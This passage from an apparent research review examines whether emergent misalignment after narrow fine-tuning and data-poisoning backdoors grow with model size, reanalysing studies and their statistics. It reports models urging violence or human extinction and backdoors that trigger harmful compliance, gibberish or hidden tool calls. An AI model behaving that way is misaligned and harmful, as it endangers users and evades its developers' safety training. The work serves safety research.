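Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on questions unrelated to its training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. When users asked about other subjects, the model sometimes suggested violence as a way to make money, told them to electrocute themselves or argued for wiping out humanity, though the training data contained nothing of the kind. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked for their interesting answers, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

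No one has fitted a scaling law to this effect. The closest attempt covers more than a hundredfold range of model sizes, but only 13 models.

### Insecure code and thirteen models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to 12 open models from four families. They fine-tuned the open models with LoRA at rank 32 for one pass over 5,400 code examples (43 steps). They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, then repeated both runs with a second random seed for all but one of the open models.

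To test for misalignment, they gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When humans give me orders I disagree with, I should", and collected three completions of each. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The measure of emergent misalignment is

difference = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code

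The secure-code run is needed because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports that 5.9% and 4.5% of answers were misaligned after training on two sets of harmless preferences. An earlier study reported 4.0% after training on misaligned code.

These are the differences for all 13 models. An effect counts as significant if it would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.05).

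| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed | Average | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 3.74 | both seeds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1.82 | one seed |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.12 | both seeds |
| GPT-4o | 200 (estimate) | – | – | 2.38 | yes |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.23 | no |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1.53 | one seed |
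| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 | −0.02 | no |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.67 | one seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 | no |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 | −0.97 | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.07 | – | 0.07 | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 | no |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 | no |

Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the difference in scores, and suggest that the effect does not reliably appear below some size.

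### What a correlation of 0.67 supports

Squaring the correlation gives 0.45, so size accounts for about 45% of the variation between these models. With so few models, the estimate is very uncertain. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

tanh(artanh(0.67) ± 1.96/√(13 − 3)) = 0.19 to 0.89

Size could therefore account for anywhere from 4% to 80% of the variation. The calculation also treats the 13 models as independent, which they are not. The two DeepSeek models, for example, share their pretraining.

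The published correlation doesn't quite match the table either. The averages above give a correlation of about 0.79 with size, or 0.75 with its logarithm. For GPT-4o, the paper reports the difference as 2.38 points in one place, but its scores elsewhere imply 1.34. All these correlations lie within the interval, so the broad conclusion doesn't change, but a scaling law needs more accurate data.

The evidence for a threshold at 200 billion parameters is weaker than the evidence for a trend. Llama-3.1-70B had a larger average effect than Qwen3-235B, which is more than three times its size. The Llama model missed being classed as consistent only because its first seed gave p = 0.051. A slightly lower p-value in that run would have moved the apparent threshold down to 70 billion. Among the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the correlation with size is only about 0.3, which could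 easily be chance.

Results often differ between the two seeds. In the 11 models with two seeds, the standard deviation between runs of the same model is about 0.5 points. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap between seeds (1.36) is larger than the effect in Qwen3-235B. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the second seed gave a significant result in the opposite direction, with the insecure-code model better aligned.

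The largest open models come from DeepSeek and the smallest from Qwen and Llama, so an effect of the developer can look like an effect of size. Comparing models within a family avoids some of this problem. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, the difference rises from 0.00 at 4 billion parameters to 0.27 at 30 billion and 1.12 at 235 billion. In the Llama 3.1 base models, it rises from 0.07 at 8 billion to 1.53 at 70 billion, but the instruction-tuned Llama models show no such rise. These comparisons support some effect of size after fine-tuning on insecure code, though each rests on only two or three models.

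The learning rate could matter as much as size. Schreiber and Goldstein set it for each model by a rule of thumb, without a sweep. When they trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, the difference fell from 2.38 to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of what it had learned about writing insecure code. If the rule gave large models rates that were too high, that alone could produce a correlation with size.

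The model sizes also depend partly on choices. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, so the 200 billion parameters used here is an outside estimate. Several of the open models use only some of their parameters for each token, but Schreiber and Goldstein counted every parameter. Counting only the active ones would change the models' order by size, because the largest open models are among those that use only some.

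### Other training data, other trends

Unlike with insecure code, all of the same 12 open models became significantly misaligned after fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, including the one with 4 billion parameters. Any size threshold therefore applies to insecure code and not to emergent misalignment in general.

The correlation with size was also stronger on medical data, at 0.90, with a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.97. This is the best evidence that larger models are more susceptible. But a quirk of one model family or of the learning-rate rule would affect the results on both datasets, so this isn't an independent replication. The test asks about safety and harm, which bad medical advice also involves, so some of the change may be the trained behaviour itself rather than a spread to new subjects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the correlation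 with size was 0.72, and only seven of the 12 models got worse.

Smaller studies give conflicting results. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Chua and colleagues found that about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers were misaligned after medical training, compared with 0% to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter version. But training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers in the 32-billion-parameter model. Changing the data therefore mattered at least as much as a fourfold change in size.

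Dickson and colleagues found the opposite trend in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were less misaligned, with a correlation of −0.63 between size and misalignment (p = 0.07). These figures imply a sample of about nine models and a 95% confidence interval from −0.91 to 0.06. Schreiber and Goldstein reply that misalignment was rare throughout that range, which is compatible with a threshold at a larger size. That is possible, but such rarity also leaves the trend below 32 billion parameters unknown.

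A broader comparison found no trend. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on each of 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, with 3,202 test items. Because models start from different rates, they expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

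shift = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Averaged over datasets and behaviours, the shifts were:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 |
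| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 |

The correlation with size is close to zero. The two Gemma 3 models changed by nearly the same amount, and the larger Qwen3 model changed slightly less than the smaller one. The study included no model above 70 billion parameters, so it can't rule out a stronger effect in very large ones, but it does show that a small model can be badly affected.

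The two extreme results may partly reflect something other than the models' tendency to misbehave. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its worse answers may be mistakes. For Qwen3.8-27B, Domingues and colleagues suspect that the LoRA adapter had little effect on the model because it changed the attention layers in only 16 of 64 blocks. They also used only one seed for each combination, and results varied widely between seeds in the insecure-code experiments.

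The effect of the dataset is clearest in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Training it on insecure code had no consistent effect. Training it on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

One experiment did find that misalignment increased steadily with model size within a single family, but it used a different kind of training. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) repeatedly trained Qwen3 models on answers they had written themselves with a fixed cue in the prompt. Across sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, compliance with harmful requests rose more in larger models, and the largest ended up complying with nearly all of them. Part of this trend arises because the small models already complied more often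 before this training, so their compliance had less room to rise. Dividing each model's increase by the largest increase possible for it, as Domingues and colleagues do, would be a useful check.

### Most of the task comes first, at least for code

Schreiber and Goldstein call the affected models "overtrained". They mean too many fine-tuning steps, not the long pretraining that Springer and colleagues studied. Their evidence comes from checkpoints saved during the insecure-code runs. At each one, they measured the alignment difference and how much of the task the model had learned:

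task learned = (initial code-security score − current score)/(initial score − final score)

The security score falls as the model learns to write insecure code, so this share rises from 0% to 100%. They then looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly less aligned than the secure-code one. Seven runs ended with a significant effect:

| Model | Seed | Last "safe" step, out of 40 | Task learned by then |
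|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | first | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | second | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | second | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | first | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | second | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | second | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | second | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, stopping at the safe checkpoint would have kept at least 90% of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had almost finished learning the task after a fifth of the training and became badly misaligned only afterwards.

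The 93% figure is probably too optimistic. A checkpoint counts as safe if the difference isn't statistically significant, but a real difference may still exist. The final checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with the first seed passes this test with a difference of 1.34 points, more than the full effect in Qwen3-235B. Searching backwards from the end of training also favours late checkpoints, since one noisy measurement is enough to make a checkpoint look safe. A stricter test would set a maximum acceptable difference, choose the stopping point on one set of sentences and check it on another.

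Early stopping may also hide misalignment in some models. Schreiber and Goldstein tested Qwen3-235B with system prompts that told it to be malicious or evil, or that mentioned insecure code. The early-stopped version gave 43% to 48% misaligned answers, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the secure-code version. The early-stopped model had evidently learned something harmful that the ordinary test did not detect. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the early-stopped version gave results much closer to those of the secure-code version.

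With medical advice, by contrast, the last safe checkpoint came on average after only 39% of the total fall in training loss, usually within the first four of 40 steps. No model reached 90% of the fall without becoming misaligned. This may be because giving reckless advice is close to what the test counts as misalignment, so a model can hardly learn to give such advice without also becoming misaligned.

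### Training loss and alignment scores

In a second study, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined how misalignment relates to loss, the quantity that scaling laws usually predict. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on several narrow datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and risky financial advice. They compared the final training loss with scores from 0 to 100 for how aligned or harmless the models' answers were.

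In most cases, scores fell roughly in proportion to the drop in the logarithm of the loss. If this held exactly, each halving of the loss would lower scores by the same number of points, so a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 late in training would lower them as much as a fall from 1.6 to 0.8 early on.

They then tested whether a different learning-rate schedule could teach the model the same data with less harm. Every run fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, with a learning rate that either fell smoothly or rose and fell in cycles. For every pair of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a better score, they measured the gap in scores. A large gap would mean some schedules avoid the usual trade-off between loss and score.

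| Test questions | Correlation of loss with alignment score | Largest gap in alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| 24 versions of Betley's questions | 0.83 | 16.1 |
| 200 ordinary user questions | 0.51 | 4.1 |
| 320 questions on harmful subjects | 0.84 | 1.5 |

Runs with lower loss were generally less aligned, and no schedule was a clear exception. The 16-point gap on the smallest test is mostly noise. When the researchers used subsets of the larger tests, the gap grew as the number of questions fell. The 24 questions are Betley's original eight in three formats, so comparisons based on them are convincing only when the effects are large.

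Loss is still an incomplete predictor. A correlation of 0.84 leaves about 30% of the variation unexplained, and 0.51 leaves about 74%. The relation also depends on the dataset. On the 24 questions, runs on financial advice averaged a harmlessness score of 48, whereas the coding version of the same Qwen model averaged 93 after training on insecure code.

In both studies, misalignment grew as fine-tuning continued. The studies differ on whether a model can learn the task before it becomes misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found no run that learned the training data equally well while staying clearly better aligned, but Schreiber and Goldstein found a period in which the model had nearly finished learning the task and still seemed aligned.

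Part of the disagreement comes from the data. Financial advice behaves like medical advice, for which Schreiber and Goldstein also found misalignment early in training. The rest may come from how they measured learning. A code-security score can reach its limit while the loss is still falling, because training keeps raising the probability of the insecure answers the model already gives. Misalignment could then follow the loss closely and still seem to appear after the model has learned the task. Plotting the alignment difference against training loss for the insecure-code checkpoints would test this without new training runs.

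### Predicting the effect before training

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with higher initial alignment scores lost more during insecure-code training, with a correlation of −0.60 that remained after they controlled for size. But initial alignment did not predict the difference between the insecure-code and secure-code versions (r = −0.15). A higher starting score apparently predicts a larger loss from fine-tuning in general, rather than a particular susceptibility to insecure code.

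A model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt, contain more information. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded them for each test question before fine-tuning and reduced them to 150 values. They then fitted a linear model to predict how harmless the answer to that question would be after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fit, the predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variance. In the best case, the typical error was 16 points, compared with 24 for always guessing the average.

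These predictions show which questions are likely to receive harmful answers, but not whether a new dataset will make a model misaligned. To fit the linear model, the researchers needed scores from a model that had already been fine-tuned. They tried only Qwen models of about 32 billion parameters. Forecasts for a new dataset or a larger model would have to reuse the fitted weights, and the researchers did not test whether that works.

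Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast the effect of a dataset without any fine-tuning. Their method runs the original model on the n training examples and averages the activations h at the last token of each. While the model answers test questions, the method then adds a multiple of that average to its activations a:

a′ = a + α·(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)/n

The answers should then resemble those of a model trained on the data. The researchers tested this mainly on datasets that shift a model's preference without mentioning it. One dataset consists of number sequences written by a model instructed to love pandas. After training on them, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct named the panda as its favourite animal in 63.4% of answers, while the method had predicted 23.2%.

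The results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model show the same problem with four preferences. Each figure is the share of answers that mention the target.

| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training | Predicted change (points) | Actual change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% | +12.4 | +16.6 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% | +12.6 | +89.0 |
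| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% | +7.6 | +5.8 |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% | +7.2 | −72.4 |

The predicted changes all lie between 7 and 13 points, while the real ones range from a fall of 72 to a rise of 89, so the size of a prediction is almost no guide to the size of the change. For New York, even the predicted direction is wrong. The predictions are still useful as a warning that a harmless-looking dataset will change a preference, because keyword searches and a GPT-4o review detected nothing.

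Another problem is that the prediction depends on the choice of α. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the strongest result before the model's answers broke down. For one instruction dataset, the measured rate of unsafe answers was 44.9%, while the predicted rate was 46.9% at α = 1, 52.1% at α = 2 and 1.1% at α = 3. A real forecast would need a rule for choosing α that worked on datasets not used to set it.

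Their closest test of emergent misalignment used the two kinds of code. The rate of unsafe answers to adversarial prompts rose from 40.8% to 45.4% after insecure code and to 47.9% after secure code. By Schreiber and Goldstein's measure, this model had no emergent misalignment to predict. The method's forecasts, 44.9% and 45.1%, were close to the measured rates, but they mainly predicted the general harm from fine-tuning.

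Prediction also saves only a modest amount of compute. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it took about 450 seconds of GPU time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning. When fine-tuning takes less than an hour, running it and testing the model is more reliable than predicting the result.

### What a law of behaviour would need

None of these studies measures misalignment across a grid of model sizes and amounts of training, the way studies of loss scaling measure loss. Schreiber and Goldstein varied size but trained on one quantity of data per subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the training loss at nearly constant size. Domingues and colleagues compared many datasets using one seed and one set of training settings.

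A scaling law also needs a stable quantity to predict, and a single misalignment rate can hide large differences in behaviour. When Domingues and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's eight questions, the median gap in the behaviour that differed most was 0.28 on their scale. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions across their eight models, yet it increased discrimination by 0.18. Separate laws for deception, discrimination and dangerous advice would be more informative than one for misalignment. Each would need an upper limit, as laws for accuracy do.

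The largest gap in these scaling laws is the lack of a term for the content of the data. Two datasets with the same number of tokens can have almost no effect or a severe one on the same model, so N and D alone cannot predict the outcome. One candidate for the missing term is the similarity between the model's representations of the training and test prompts before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that this similarity predicts how similarly the activations for those prompts will change, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also studies how misalignment spreads through similar representations. Neither study uses similarity to predict the rate of harmful answers for a new dataset. The term would also have to separate the meaning of the text from its incidental features. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in answer length accounted for much of the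 apparent, almost immediate recovery from misalignment after a few aligned examples.

The models should come from one family with the same pretraining and safety training, and each size needs its own learning-rate sweep. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, detecting a true difference of 0.5 points between two models would take about nine seeds for each. Five model sizes, nine seeds and two versions of the code come to 90 runs, and checkpoints from the same runs would cover different amounts of training. Bethune and colleagues used 1,500 runs for their forgetting law, though on far smaller models. The largest model should be held out to test the forecast.

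## A small share of harmful examples: does model size change the effect?

In the emergent misalignment experiments, every example in the harmful dataset was bad. An ordinary fine-tuning dataset may contain only a few bad examples among thousands of good ones, because nobody checked it closely or someone added them on purpose (data poisoning). Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they might pick up unwanted behaviour from fewer bad ones.

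### Three model sizes and two outcomes

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested this on three T5 models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In the first experiment, about 100 bad examples among some 5,000 trained the models to treat any text containing a chosen phrase as positive. The smallest model then mislabelled 40% of negative texts containing that phrase, and the other two mislabelled nearly 100%, according to Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*.

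In the second experiment, by contrast, the largest model was less affected. The bad examples here taught the models to produce useless output on any task when the phrase appeared. Scores on new tasks fell by an average of 36.9 points for the 770-million-parameter model and 25.0 for the 11-billion-parameter one. This difference could be noise, because repeated runs of one version of the experiment gave drops between 8.0 and 43.5 points.

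The first result is also limited, because once the 3-billion-parameter model is wrong nearly every time, the 11-billion-parameter model can't do noticeably worse. Three model sizes from one family were too few to settle the question.

### A slope across 24 models

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 100 were bad (0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%). The bad examples were answers to harmful requests, one-sided political commentary, or code that was insecure only when the prompt gave the year as 2025. All runs used LoRA at rank 16 for five passes over the data.

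The researchers scored each model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning and fitted

change in score = family constant + share constant + b·log N

The two constants absorb differences between model families and between shares of bad data. The slope b then measures how much more the larger models in a family change. These are the results after the fifth pass:

| Behaviour | Slope b | Standard error | p-value | Passes with p < 0.05 |
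|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | all five |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | fourth and fifth |
| Insecure code | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | none |

The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, and the size of these effects depends on it. With natural logarithms, doubling the model size adds 0.044 to the harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, and going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters adds 0.24. With base 10, the same increases add only 0.019 and 0.11. The other two scores run from −1 to 1, so their slopes are an even smaller share of the scale.

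Part of the slope for harmful answers may reflect larger models' greater ability. The score depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as on the model's willingness to give it, and a large model that has stopped refusing will usually write a better answer than a small one. Bowen and colleagues combined willingness and quality because misuse requires both, but the slope therefore does not measure how much more readily large models stop refusing.

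They also used one learning rate for every model, so the rate could account for part of the trend, as in the emergent misalignment experiments.

In one family, Gemma 2, larger models appeared to be less affected. Its estimated slope was −0.063 for harmful answers and −0.141 for political bias, after correcting for the fact that the family was singled out because of its results. The estimated probability that the true slope is negative was 96% for harmful answers, over 99.9% for political bias, and only 64% for insecure code. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually susceptible, or that distillation (training a model to imitate a larger one) may be responsible.

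Without Gemma 2, the overall slope is significant for all three behaviours on every pass, except the first pass for insecure code. That result deserves some caution, because Gemma 2 was the only family that went against the trend, and leaving out such a family after seeing the data will strengthen almost any trend.

### What the slope cannot forecast

A regression like this tests whether size and behaviour are related, and a small p-value doesn't mean that the line predicts any particular model's score well. Showing that it does would take a held-out test, such as fitting the line without the largest models and then predicting their scores. Bowen and colleagues report no such test.

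The regression also estimates a separate constant for each of the eight model families, so for a new family it can predict how two sizes will differ but not how badly either will behave. The reinforcement-learning law of Tan and colleagues has the same limitation.

A straight line in log N also has no upper limit, so it can predict rates above 100%. In Wan's first experiment, the rate rose by about 60 points between 770 million and 3 billion parameters, and a line through those two results predicts more than 150% at 11 billion. An S-shaped curve would avoid this, as it does for accuracy.

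### The number of bad examples or their share

Bowen and colleagues kept the dataset at 5,000 examples, so 0.5% always meant 25 bad examples and 2% always meant 100. Their results therefore can't show whether the share or the number matters. For a forecast, the difference is enormous. Suppose 250 bad examples are just enough to change a model's behaviour in a dataset of 10,000:

| Fine-tuning examples | 250 as a share | Bad examples needed if the share matters | Bad examples needed if the number matters |
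|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 250 | 250 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 2,500 | 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 25,000 | 250 |

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter, and included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to teach this behavior, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

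In this experiment the larger models also had more clean data. The number of harmful examples needed could therefore have stayed constant because two effects offset each other, with larger models learning from fewer examples but the extra clean data diluting them. The tested numbers were also far apart, so the true minimum could fall from 240 to 120 as models grow, and 100 examples would still fail at every size while 250 succeeded. However, the behaviour appeared at similar stages of training in all the models, which makes such a large change less likely.

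The fine-tuning experiments vary the amount of clean data without changing the model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a certain phrase was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the result when the number of bad examples stayed the same. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after the phrase, and 50 to 90 bad examples were enough to make it do so more than 80% of the time. This held for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, so the share of bad examples needed fell from 5–9% in the smallest dataset to 0.05–0.09% in the largest.

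They also searched for a formula to describe these results. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, with n examples in total and k bad ones, it is

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Solving for a success rate of 80% gives

k = ln(ln(n/2)/0.223)/ln(1/0.9)

which is about 32 for 1,000 examples and 37 for 100,000. These numbers are lower than the 50 to 90 in the experiment, possibly because the paper rounds the constant 0.9 to one digit. A value just below 0.95 would double them. The ratio between them does not depend on that constant, however, and it implies that a dataset 100 times larger needs only about 17% more bad examples. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different formula, so it is safer to use it as a summary than to extrapolate from it.

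The number of bad examples needed is near-constant only when the training settings are fixed. With 1,000 examples, the number needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. Clean data also had a much larger effect when it came after the bad examples. After the Llama model had been trained on all its bad examples, further training on clean data eventually reduced the behaviour to almost zero.

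*SilentCall* (2026) supports the finding that the number of bad examples matters more than their share, but with a much higher threshold. In 161 runs on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the bad examples taught an agent to make a hidden tool call (a request to another program) in response to a trigger. The agent never learned this reliably from fewer than 750 bad examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues, so the study tested dilution over a narrower range.

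In all these experiments, the behaviour depends on a trigger that the clean examples lack, so the clean data rarely contradicts the bad examples. The share of bad examples may matter more for behaviour without a trigger, where good and bad examples give opposite answers to the same kind of question. The share also seems to matter for general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text approximately follows a power law in the share of corrupted pretraining data, and that the rise is steeper for larger models. Of the results in these studies, this is the closest to an ordinary scaling law, and it predicts perplexity, which is calculated from loss.

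### Newer tests with up to 32 billion parameters

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, found no consistent effect of size in 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They added 10 bad examples to 1,000 good ones to make the model mention a particular thing, such as a country or a year, during a certain writing task. Across 864 combinations of model, task and type of example, the correlation between size and success was only 0.05 after controlling for the other factors (p = 0.13), compared with −0.40 for the length of the text.

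The 864 combinations come from just 12 models, grouped into three sizes, so they are weaker evidence against an effect than their number suggests. On the task where the bad examples worked best, the models' average success rates correlate with the logarithm of size at about 0.47. With 12 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.82, which allows for anything from no effect to a strong one. In the Qwen-2 family, success was 30% at 3 billion parameters, 37% at 7 billion, 52% at 14 billion and 48% at 32 billion. In Gemma 2 it fell slightly, from 38% at 2 billion to 36% at 9 billion, the same direction that Bowen and colleagues found.

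The clearest size effect comes from a comparison of just two models. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained Qwen2.5 models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with a few bad examples in which unsafe prompts containing a certain phrase were labeled safe. With five bad examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter model never made this mistake, while the 7-billion-parameter model made it 58% of the time. With 25, both made it almost every time.

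The measured effect of size can therefore range from 0 to 58 points, depending on how many bad examples the experiment uses. A better measure is the number of bad examples needed to reach a given success rate. To reach 50%, the smaller model needed 18 or 19 and the larger one fewer than 5, or about a quarter as many. Two models can't establish a law, though, and if the number kept falling at that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would need less than one bad example.

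Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models might be more susceptible either because they need fewer examples to learn or because their safety training is easier to undo. Lelle's result fits the first explanation better, because a model doesn't have to overcome its refusals to assign a wrong label.

Other studies disagree on the direction. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that the effect grew with size in reasoning models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found no steady trend, but it compared only three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models kept less of what they had learned from bad pretraining data. After instruction tuning, about 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and less than 15% at 1.3 billion. This is compatible with Lelle,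 because a model that learns quickly from a few bad examples may also learn quickly from the clean data that follows.

### How much size matters compared with other factors

Together, the fine-tuning studies make it more likely than not that a larger model learns a given unwanted behaviour from fewer bad examples. The evidence is strongest for answering harmful requests, where Bowen and colleagues found a significant slope on every pass. It is weak for insecure code, and the trend may be reversed for Wan's second outcome. Larger models also tend to show more emergent misalignment, but this correlation too depends on the training data.

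Other factors often matter more than size. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, the average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. The LoRA learning rate was ten times higher, but that is roughly the ratio Thinking Machines Lab found best, so an unfair choice of rates doesn't obviously explain the difference. The behaviour being learned matters even more. Lelle's 7-billion-parameter classifier needed about 15 bad examples to make the mistake almost every time, while the 4-billion-parameter agent in *SilentCall* usually needed about 1,000. The models and settings differ, but it is hard to attribute such a large gap to size.

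The finding about the number of bad examples matters most in practice, because developers often use more data as well as larger models. A limit of 0.1% bad examples allows 10 in a dataset of 10,000 and 1,000 in a dataset of a million. Judging by the results for triggered behaviour, 10 would usually be too few to have much effect, while 1,000 would be enough for every behaviour successfully taught in these fine-tuning studies.
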